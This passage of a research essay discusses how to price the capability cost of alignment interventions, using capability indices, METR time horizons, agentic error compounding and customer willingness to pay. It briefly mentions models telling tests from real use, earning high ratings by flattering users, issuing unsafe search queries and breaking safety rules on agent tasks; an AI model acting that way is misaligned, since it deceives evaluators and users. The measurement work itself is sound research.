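| Telling tests from real use | Yes | No | Intended |
| Helping researchers design AI tests | Yes, under "AI testing" | Yes | Collateral |
| Writing a convincing liar in a novel | No | Yes | Collateral |
| Everyday physical reasoning | No | Yes | Collateral |
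| High ratings earned by flattering users | No | Probably not | Collateral for now, with a note |

Both conditions are necessary. A developer could satisfy the first by naming something as broad as "strategic reasoning", which would excuse nearly every loss, even though users would want most of those abilities back. The second condition alone would let the developer decide what users want after seeing the results. The developer should ask actual users, including specialists such as novelists and security researchers, whether they would want the lost ability back, without mentioning that the intervention removed it.

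The flattery example shows that the rule can be too strict, since it counts a loss against the developer even though hardly anyone regrets it. The developer can easily remedy this by publishing the compute figure both with and without that loss, as for disputed dual-use questions, and by naming the loss in advance for the next model.

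## Can one index of general capability settle the weights?

After setting aside the intended losses, a developer must still decide how much weight to give the compute penalty for each skill that should have survived. Weights chosen by hand are open to dispute, and a developer who has already seen the results could pick ones that make its own intervention look better. A capability index seems to avoid these problems. It combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one estimate of overall ability, using a statistical fit to determine how much each benchmark contributes. The developer could then convert the drop in that estimate into a single compute penalty.

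A single index of general capability works well if the intervention weakens a model in roughly the way that less training would, but badly if the loss is confined to a few capabilities. Many of the losses measured so far have been narrow in this way.

### How the fit works

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and predict every score from these:

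score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise from there. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that the slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the benchmark is very sensitive over a narrow range of capability, while a mixture of easy and hard questions covers a wider range less precisely.

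Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. They then estimated every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Many solutions fit equally well, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

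This method can compare two models that were never run on the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The published index uses an easier-to-read scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates a change of method to November 2026. The new version keeps the same curve but gives each capability a range of plausible values and estimates how noisy each benchmark is.

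### What each benchmark contributes

Nobody sets the weights in this procedure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| Capability index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
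| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose a model scores 50% on both ARC-AGI and WeirdML, and an intervention lowers its ARC-AGI score to 40%. The estimated loss of capability is about 1.9 index points based on ARC-AGI alone, and zero based on WeirdML alone. For small changes, a least-squares fit averages the two estimates, weighting each by the square of the slope of that benchmark's curve of score against capability. ARC-AGI therefore gets 87% of the weight and WeirdML 13%, so an index fitted to these two benchmarks falls by 1.7 points. If WeirdML had dropped to 40% instead, the index would have fallen by only 0.6 points, even though the estimated loss based on WeirdML alone would be 5 points.

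This is a sensible way to estimate capability, because a few points on a shallow benchmark could easily be noise and are therefore weak evidence about the model. But the weight reflects how well a benchmark separates models, which has little to do with how much anyone would miss the skill.

People still choose which benchmarks go into the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so an intervention that damages mathematics would register as a larger loss of compute than one that does equal damage to, say, nursing advice. Using the index moves the argument from the weights to the choice of benchmarks, where it is less visible. One advantage is that other people made those choices, before the developer saw any results.

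### From the index to compute

The link between benchmark scores and compute goes back to Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first such sum, or component, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%.

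Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the same compute produced different levels of capability in different families. Ruan and colleagues could therefore express any model's ability as the compute that a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match it. The compute penalty is the same calculation with the untreated models as the reference family.

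Under their conversion, though, the same model could be equivalent to different amounts of Llama 2 compute on different tasks. This is because they first weighted the components to predict one particular task, a step that a single index omits.

Ho and colleagues relate their index to compute with a similar straight line:

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

*F* is training compute, *k* is the capability gained for each unit increase in ln *F*, and *b* reflects the quality of the training method and data. If an intervention lowers *b* without changing *k*, the lines of capability against ln *F* with and without it are parallel, and the penalty and the compute multiple agree. If the index then falls by *d*, the retained compute share is e^(−*d*/*k*).

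The weak point is *k*, which Ho and colleagues estimated from three families of four Llama models each. They got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. With the average value, a drop of 0.05 in the index means a compute penalty of 26%, but the penalty ranges from 22% to 34% across the three families. At the pace they measured, the best models gain 0.05 in about a month. On the published scale, doubling compute adds very roughly 3 points.

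### One dimension or several

An index only makes sense if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. They do. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One passage in Epoch's notes gives these two figures the other way round, presumably by mistake.)

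Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index, which by then covered 39 benchmarks. The first component captured about half the variation, and all its weights were positive and fairly similar. The twelve largest ranged from 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. So a model that does well on one of these tests will probably do well on the rest. The index also tracks METR's time horizons closely, which is some evidence that it measures more than skill at exams.

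Half the variation is much less than the 80% that Ruan and colleagues found. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the later analysis had to fill in many missing scores and included tests of vision and agentic skills. But it wouldn't be surprising if a single number explained less of the variation across a wider range of tests.

The second component in Epoch's analysis is smaller and only borderline significant. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model does office work or operates a computer, and negative weights to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it and GPT-5 scores lowest, which is why it is called "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives a more recent example of such a split. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the index, 166, and led on mathematics benchmarks but not on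 software engineering.

Epoch found two factors, but the *ADELE technical blog* lists one study that found three and another that found only one. It attributes the disagreement partly to changes in which AI systems were available to test.

In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch extended the index to four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic skills, and older question-answering tests. They also added scores for groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, which is partly why they needed more than one axis. People find many abstract puzzles easy and graduate science hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did.

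The four-axis model was also much harder to fit. Results existed for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated fits produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions. One assumption was that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last, but a developer shouldn't assume that about a treated model. Even with the added assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently. A developer who used the four axes would get four penalties and still have to decide how to weight them.

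### The deep and contingent explanations

Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's heavy investment in agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

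If one deep ability underlies performance across tasks, damage to it would show up everywhere, and the index would measure it well. If the correlation between abilities is contingent, an intervention could destroy one ability and leave the others untouched. Most interventions probably do some general and some specific damage. Even if one deep ability governs reasoning, deleting every article about volcanoes from the training data would mostly hurt knowledge of volcanoes.

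### Rising together and falling together

The correlations come from comparing different models, most of which differ in size, data and release date. A newer, larger model is usually better at both chemistry and coding because its developer improved both. Similarly, children's heights and vocabularies rise together because both rise with age, but a child who misses a year of school may fall behind in vocabulary while still growing normally. Epoch cautions that models released many years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

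Scores that rise together across models have often not fallen together under an intervention. For example, Yuan's preference training badly damaged one skill and barely affected another.

An index can hide losses like these almost completely. In a hypothetical index of 39 benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50% on every benchmark. The table shows how three interventions change the model's index, with the benchmarks' slopes and difficulties held fixed. In the last row, one of the 39 benchmarks is an easy one on which the model scored 95% before the intervention.

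| Effect of the intervention | Fall in the index | Compute penalty at 3 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark falls from 50% to 10% | 0.41 | 9% |
| All 39 benchmarks fall from 50% to 49% | 0.40 | 9% |
| One easy benchmark falls from 95% to 55% | 0.08 | 2% |

A score of 10% on the first benchmark would, on its own, indicate a capability of about 128, a compute penalty of more than 99%. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the loss on that benchmark equals more than a year and a half of progress, while the fall of 0.4 in the index equals about 11 days. Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's o1 model is almost 3 points wide. Comparing a treated model with its untreated version on the same tests should be more precise, but a fall of 0.4 would still be easy to miss.

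The first two rows are nearly identical, but few users would consider the two losses equal. Whether 9% is a fair figure for the first depends on whether that skill makes up a thirty-ninth of what people want from the model, which the fit doesn't measure.

The last row is worse, because it concerns basic skills. Near the top of the curve, the score barely changes with capability, so a least-squares fit treats a surprising score there mostly as noise. But if a model used to get 95% on simple tasks and now gets 55%, many people would consider it broken. (Epoch's newer fit would give somewhat different figures, but the pattern should be similar.)

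A narrower index helps somewhat. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The first two keep the general index's benchmark slopes and difficulties but estimate a model's capability only from benchmarks in that field. If the benchmark that fell to 10% were one of four in software engineering, the software index would fall by about 4 points, ten times as much as the general one. But the developer couldn't convert that drop into compute at 3 points per doubling, because Epoch scales the domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, which hides any difference in how fast the fields improve. The developer would have to estimate the conversion for each field from a series of untreated models of different sizes.

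The general index can also help check whether a single price makes sense. Suppose an intervention lowers a model's index from 150 to 145. If the loss resembles the effect of less training, the model's score should fall from about 59% to 49% on WeirdML and from 72% to 48% on ARC-AGI, and its scores on the other benchmarks should also be close to those expected at 145. If the WeirdML score hasn't changed and the ARC-AGI score has dropped to 35%, the loss isn't general, and the developer should report the affected skills separately.

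The developer should compare changes in scores here rather than the scores themselves, because untreated models also deviate from the curve. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted at identifying where a photograph was taken.

### Lewis's objection and the move to compute

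A different objection applies even when every skill falls together. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the data don't establish this. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap comes from the curve Epoch chose. Lewis compares this to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal only because the scale's designers defined them that way.

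Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve, so the data give no real reason to prefer either. But the two can convert the same drop in score into different drops in the index. On an S-curve with a slope of 0.1, a fall from 95% to 90% corresponds to 7.5 index points and a fall from 55% to 50% corresponds to 2. On a straight line that is equally steep in the middle, both falls correspond to 2 points.

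Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the broad trend, since the index agrees closely with a simple ranking of the models. It might not matter at all for a compute penalty, which depends on finding the untreated model that does as well as the treated one. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which two models match.

This answer is correct for a single benchmark. It is also correct for an index if the loss is general, because the treated model then has the same scores as some smaller untreated model, and any curve will give the two the same index. It fails when the loss is uneven, because the curve also affects how much each benchmark counts. Here is an invented case with two benchmarks of equal slope:

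| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Index with S-curve | Index with straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, full compute | 95% | 50% | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Untreated, half compute | 93% | 43% | 147.1 | 148.2 |
| Treated, full compute | 75% | 50% | 148.3 | 146.0 |

With the S-curve, the treated model scores higher than the untreated model that had half the compute, so its penalty is below 50%. With the straight line it scores lower, so its penalty is above 50%. If every halving of compute lowers the index by the same amount, the penalties are 34% and 79% respectively. The models are the same in both calculations, but the S-curve gives less weight to the 20-point loss on the easy benchmark because the model was near the maximum score, while the straight line counts the loss in full.

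Converting to compute therefore avoids Lewis's objection for general losses but not for uneven ones. Even for general losses, the developer has to match the treated model against untreated models of similar ability. Dividing a fall in the index by an average value of *k* makes the objection apply again, because it assumes that a point is worth the same amount of compute everywhere on the scale.

Lewis's other main worry is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Researchers tend to build tests that separate the current best models, and lately many of these tests have covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. By Lewis's rough count, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Because a benchmark's weight is proportional to the square of its slope, a newer benchmark would have a little over twice the weight of an older one, other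 things being equal. The same loss of coding ability could then convert to more compute in one version of the index than in the previous one, even though neither the treated nor the untreated model has changed. A developer who wants to compare interventions over several years should keep the set of benchmarks and their fitted slopes and difficulties fixed, and recalculate the old prices whenever it updates them.

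Lewis also points out that a ratio of compute isn't a ratio of capability. If one model needs a tenth of the compute to match another, it is ten times as efficient to train, but it wouldn't necessarily be ten times as capable with equal compute. Likewise, a 50% penalty doesn't mean that the treated model is half as capable or useful.

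## How much should agentic skills count?

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running a program, noticing an error and changing its plan. One bad step can spoil everything after it, so a loss that barely lowers scores on single questions may make the agent fail a large share of long tasks. A developer who measures only short questions and answers will probably set the price of an intervention too low. Testing other skills may not reveal the loss, since Epoch's second component already suggested that performance on computer and office work can vary separately from performance on mathematics.

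### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an untreated model gets 99% of steps right and an intervention lowers this to 98.5%. If a single mistake always ruins the task, the chance of finishing an *n*-step task is the success rate per step raised to the power *n*.

| Steps in the task | Untreated model | Treated model | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98.5% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 86% | 4.5 |
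| 50 | 61% | 47% | 13.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 22% | 14.5 |
| 300 | 5% | 1% | 3.8 |

A model with a success rate of *p* per step completes half of the tasks that are ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps long. When its error rate per step rises from 1% to 1.5%, that length falls by a third, from about 69 steps to 46.

A benchmark of single steps would need about 4,000 questions for the half-point drop to be twice its standard error. With tasks of 100 steps, about 80 would be enough. The loss can also be hard to detect on very long tasks, because both models fail nearly all of them.

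This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them, but real agents do recover from some mistakes. If both models repair 80% of their errors, the damaging errors fall to 0.2% and 0.3% of steps. The task lengths they can complete half the time rise to about 346 and 231 steps, so the treated model's is still only two thirds as long.

But an intervention could also damage the model's ability to recover from errors. Suppose the model still makes errors on 1% of steps but now repairs 70% of them instead of 80%. The length again falls from 346 steps to 231, although accuracy on single steps hasn't changed. A short test would detect this loss only if it had the model continue from its own mistakes. The possibility is realistic, because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, attributes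 the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, it would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64. So a lot of failures come from something in the task that the model can't do, rather than from random slips. The formula shows why small losses can grow, but a developer shouldn't use it to predict the loss on long tasks from a score on short ones.

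### Measuring long tasks directly

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of performance on long tasks. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. (For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate.) An agent then attempts every task several times. METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results:

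chance of success = σ(β × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability index, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

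*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Progress on work that calls for judgment was less impressive. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

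To measure an intervention, a developer would run the treated and untreated models on the same tasks with the same tools and budget, count cheating the same way for both, and compare their time horizons. The ratio is much more useful than either horizon alone. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to reveal a loss of a third. But part of the uncertainty comes from the tasks and affects both models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount cancels out of the ratio. Random variation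 between runs doesn't cancel, so the developer still needs many tasks and repeated runs.

The fitted slope β can make a model's estimated horizon fall even when its performance improves. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without a few failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve became steeper. An intervention that makes a model fail an occasional easy task could therefore raise its measured horizon. Fitting one shared slope to both models removes most of this risk, and METR found that a shared slope also predicted held-out results better than separate ones.

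The estimated change in horizon also depends on the slope, β. Suppose that on tasks of a certain length the untreated model succeeds 50% of the time and the treated model 40%. The treated model's horizon is then two-thirds as long as the untreated model's if β = 1, and about half as long if β = 0.6.

The same ratio between time horizons can reflect different losses of ability, even when it is measured well. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimate from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, instead of assuming that difficulty is linear in the logarithm of that time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. A fall in horizon from 30 minutes to 3 therefore reflects a much smaller loss of ability than a fall from 5 hours to 30 minutes, though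 both are tenfold. Researchers who test interventions on small models could easily be working in the 2-to-30-minute range, where a slight loss of ability removes most of the horizon.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work being measured. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the same models' scores on the capability index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Nobody has shown that an intervention that shortens the benchmark horizon by a third would also shorten the horizon on messier work by a third. The reduction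 might be larger if the intervention mainly affects how a model copes with unclear instructions.

### Months of delay

A shorter horizon converts easily into time. If *h*₀ is the untreated model's horizon and *h*₁ the treated model's, then

delay = log₂(*h*₀/*h*₁) × doubling time

In the example with 69 and 46 steps, the ratio is 1.5, or 0.59 of a doubling if steps are proportional to human time. At 3.6 months per doubling, the treated model is about two months behind.

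The figure is intuitive, and it is roughly what a company worries about when a competitor skips the intervention. But it depends on the trend as much as on the model. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, and at that pace the same loss is a delay of nearly four months. If the rest of the field sped up, a developer's reported delay could halve even if the developer had improved nothing. Anyone who reports a delay should also give the ratio of horizons and the doubling time.

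A delay can't be converted directly into compute, because developers don't only enlarge their training runs during that time. They also improve their algorithms, their training tasks and the software around the model. If training compute doubles every six months and all growth in horizons comes from compute, a delay of 2.1 months corresponds to a compute multiple of about 1.28, or a penalty of 22%. If only half of the growth comes from compute, compute alone would take twice as long to close the gap, and the penalty would be 39%. Neither assumption has been measured. A direct measurement would use a series of untreated models, as for any other task, but this is expensive, especially because small models may not complete enough long tasks to give a signal.

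### What safety training has done to agents

Few studies measure how safety training affects tool use, and fewer still use long tasks. The most worrying result comes from *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026), which tested the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B before and after fine-tuning with AgentAlign, an existing method for making agents safer.

| Test | Before | After |
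|---|---|---|
| API-Bank (calling the right tool with the right details) | 86% | 65% |
| BFCL Multi-Turn (several dependent actions) | 64% | 17% |

The original AgentAlign paper reported little loss on an easier test. Compounding errors could explain much of the difference between the two rows. If a multi-turn task were like three API-Bank tasks in a row, the 86% API-Bank score before training would predict 64% on multi-turn tasks, which matches the actual score. The 65% after training would predict 27%, and the model did even worse. The tests differ in other ways, so the match is only suggestive. Some of the drop may also come from refusals rather than lost ability.

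Agents can be made safer without losing agentic skills. Sun, Liu and Weng found that the same untreated model behaved safely on 44% of harmful requests at the start of a session but on 72% after it had completed 20 ordinary tasks. Warming up agents in this way preserved their ability to use tools. It changes no weights, so it needs no training compute, although each session uses extra inference compute. It probably doesn't protect as well as fine-tuning, and 72% is still a low safety rate.

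Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, also found an intervention that did not reduce task accuracy. They used reinforcement learning to teach models to search for information, which made search queries up to 68.6% less safe. They then identified a direction in the models' internal activity that controlled how safe the queries were, and reduced the reward whenever activity moved towards the harmful end. Safety returned to its earlier level, and the method needed no extra training data. This is a very good result, but it covers only one agentic skill.

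Yuan's study of preference training also covered tool calls, but only single ones, and the training wasn't for safety. None of these experiments shows how safety training affects a model that can work for a day, and none gives a compute penalty.

### Pretraining or reinforcement learning

Even if agentic skill is measured perfectly, pretraining compute may not be the right unit for expressing its loss. Most of the compute penalties so far compare models by pretraining compute, the compute spent on learning to predict text, but agentic skill comes largely from reinforcement learning afterwards. A loss that looks enormous in pretraining compute may take fairly little additional reinforcement learning to repair.

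Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain of OpenAI's o1, a model with additional training in step-by-step reasoning, over GPT-4o. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining to match o1. Other benchmarks and pairs of models gave gains from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

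Suppose an intervention has a 50% penalty on such questions, measured in pretraining compute. Repairing it through pretraining would require doubling the run. A factor of 9 is 3.2 doublings, so if 20% more compute produces all of them at an even rate, one doubling takes about 6% more. That is an underestimate, because reasoning models also write much longer answers. In Epoch's comparison of two Claude models, the training and the longer answers contributed about equally to the gain. Counting only the gain from training, the repair takes about 13% more compute, still far less than the 100% needed through pretraining.

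However, the developer would give the untreated model the same reasoning training, so it isn't enough for the treated model to match a baseline without it. The relevant measure is how much *additional* reinforcement learning the treated model needs to match an untreated model that has had the full amount, and returns may have diminished by then.

The answer depends on the mix of pretraining and reinforcement learning. In a hypothetical training run that uses 100 units of compute, the developer could repair the agentic loss by increasing either pretraining or reinforcement learning by half.

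| Original split (pretraining / reinforcement learning) | Repair by pretraining | Repair by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 40 units | 10 units |
| 50 / 50 | 25 units | 25 units |

Reinforcement learning takes less compute than the alternatives when it is a small part of the compute budget. This advantage shrinks and eventually disappears as developers put more compute into it.

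Some skills are also more likely than others to take little compute to restore. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. If an intervention makes an agent worse at choosing a research direction or noticing that a client's request makes no sense, more reinforcement learning on checkable problems may not help much.

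Training that restores a lost ability might also undo the alignment. Yang and colleagues saw safety deteriorate during training on harmless search tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), which scored safety and helpfulness separately, reports a more encouraging result. Agents that were trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains. But helpfulness rose only slightly, so it isn't clear that the later training could have repaired a serious loss. A developer who claims that a loss takes little compute to fix should fix it, then measure both ability and safety again.

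For the main figure, I'd keep the ratio of pretraining to reinforcement learning fixed and ask how much smaller the whole untreated run could be and still match the treated model. This fits the definition of the compute penalty and treats agentic skills like any other capability. If the developer has tested a repair that needs less compute, I'd report the compute it uses beside that figure, along with any increase in inference compute.

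### The agentic share of published indices

Once an agentic loss has a price, the developer still has to choose its weight. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an index with explicit weights, which makes it a useful comparison. Its agentic share has risen recently:

| Version | Tests in which the model acts as an agent | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (June 2026) | GDPval-AA 20%, Terminal-Bench 16%, τ³-Bench 14% | 50% |
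| 5.0.1 | AA-Briefcase 15%, FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, Terminal-Bench 10%, AutomationBench 5% | 60% |

The weights for the older version come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and those for the newer one come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The combined shares are sums of these weights, and a stricter definition of an agentic test would make them smaller. Epoch's index has no fixed weights to compare.

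Suppose an intervention lowers scores by 10 points on every agentic test and by 1 point on everything else. The older index, which gives agentic tests a 50% share, would fall by 5.5 points, and the newer one, which gives them 60%, would fall by 6.4. The average of the seven benchmarks that Tice and colleagues used, which include no long tasks or tool use, would fall by 1 point. Raising the agentic share from 50% to 60% therefore changes the result much less than leaving agentic tests out.

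The newer index has no category called "agentic". Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each get a quarter of the weight, and agentic tests dominate the first three. This makes sense because people use agents to do other things, such as science or writing software. A developer who added a separate agentic category to an index like this one would count the same loss twice.

A large agentic share doesn't guarantee that a test captures compounding errors. AA-Briefcase simulates business projects that last several weeks, and a model can take up to 500 turns on a task. But it starts each task afresh, and later tasks may come with standard reference files in place of the model's own earlier work. A mistake in the first week therefore can't ruin the third. That is a fair way to compare models, but it could understate what happens when a user leaves an agent alone with a whole project.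 (Paid freelance projects are another way to test complete pieces of work.)

AutomationBench has a different complication, because a model scores zero on any task where it breaks a safety rule, however much of the task it completes. For example, an untreated model might complete 60% of its objectives but break a rule on 20% of tasks, while the treated model completes 54% and breaks a rule on 5%. If rule-breaking is unrelated to how much of a task the model completes, the untreated model scores 48% and the treated model about 51%. The intervention appears to have improved agentic skill, but it has made the model safer and somewhat less capable. To price the loss, the developer should compare the share of objectives completed, and report the drop in broken rules as part of the benefit.

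## How can commercial value set the weights?

Artificial Analysis chose the weights in its index by judgment, and a developer could weight its own compute penalties the same way. But a company deciding whether to adopt an alignment intervention mostly worries about losing customers to a competitor, and an average score predicts that poorly because customers buy a model for particular work, and many test it on that work. For example, Anthropic promoted Claude Fable 5 with results from the trading firm IMC's own trading-analysis tests. An intervention that lowers a model's average score by one point might lose no customers or every customer like IMC, depending on which skills got worse.

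### Revenue, wages and willingness to pay

A developer could measure a skill's commercial value by the share of revenue or usage it brings in, by the wages people earn for the same work, or by how much more customers would pay for a model slightly better at it. These measures can give very different weights.

Revenue and wages both measure what a skill is worth in total, but most interventions only make the model slightly worse at a useful skill. The developer therefore needs to know how much business that small loss would cost. A company that uses a model to sort its email would be in trouble if the model couldn't do it at all. But if the model sorts 99.9% of messages correctly, it could get slightly worse without the company cancelling.

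Wages have the same problem. A translator's hourly pay is roughly what a customer saves by using a model instead. If the translations are still good enough after the intervention, the customer saves as much as before.

Suppose a skill brings in a share *R* of revenue, and customers cut their spending on it by a fraction *s* for each percentage point of compute penalty. A small penalty of *p* points then costs the developer a fraction *R* × *s* × *p* of its revenue, so the skill's weight should be proportional to *R* × *s*. Weighting by revenue alone is correct only if *s* is the same for every skill, which is unlikely.

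### Two skills with different customers

In an invented example, coding brings in 50% of a developer's revenue and translation brings in 30%. The other 20% comes from services such as data storage, which don't depend on the model's skills. The developer gives a random sample of customers an untreated model that it trained with 10% less compute. Coding customers spend 8% less because some of them switch to a competitor, while translation customers don't notice any difference.

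| | Coding | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | 50% | 30% |
| Weight by revenue | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Fall in spending with 10% less compute | 8% | 0% |
| Weight by willingness to pay | 100% | 0% |

The developer is choosing between an intervention that mainly damages translation and one that mainly damages coding. The prices below are weighted averages of the penalties.

| Intervention | Coding penalty | Translation penalty | Price by revenue | Price by willingness to pay | Revenue lost |
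|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 29% | 40% | 16% |

With revenue weights, A's price is about three quarters of B's, although it loses only a quarter as much revenue. Willingness-to-pay weights get the ratio right. (The 16% assumes that spending keeps falling at the rate seen in the trial.)

A weight of exactly zero is risky, because customers who don't notice a 10% penalty might well notice a 40% one. But the result doesn't depend on the weight being exactly zero. If translation customers had cut their spending by 0.5%, the weights would be 96% and 4%, and A's price would be 11%.

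The trial also measures how customers react to lost *compute*, which is what the weights should reflect. A survey about quality would also require an estimate of how much quality falls when compute is reduced. Suppose coding and legal customers both spend 1% less for every point their benchmark score falls, but halving compute lowers the coding score by 8 points and the legal score by 2. Coding revenue then falls by 8% and legal revenue by 2%, so each dollar of coding revenue should get four times the weight.

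Dividing revenue between skills is harder than the example suggests, because customers often buy several together. If a company cancels its subscription because the model got worse at coding, the developer also loses what the company was paying for translation. That loss should count towards the weight for coding.

### What customers' choices suggest

Developers rarely publish trials like this, if they run them at all. The closest public evidence comes from people choosing between Anthropic's models. Its Opus models are more capable than its Sonnet models but cost more per token and use up a subscriber's quota faster. For the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) matched conversations to the occupations that usually involve such work. On Claude.ai, users chose Opus for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors'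 tasks.

Across all occupations, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on the website for every extra $10 in hourly wages, and by 2.8 points in the API, which businesses use to connect their own software to the model. At that rate, the share of API conversations using Opus would be about 17 points higher for work that pays $80 an hour than for work that pays $20.
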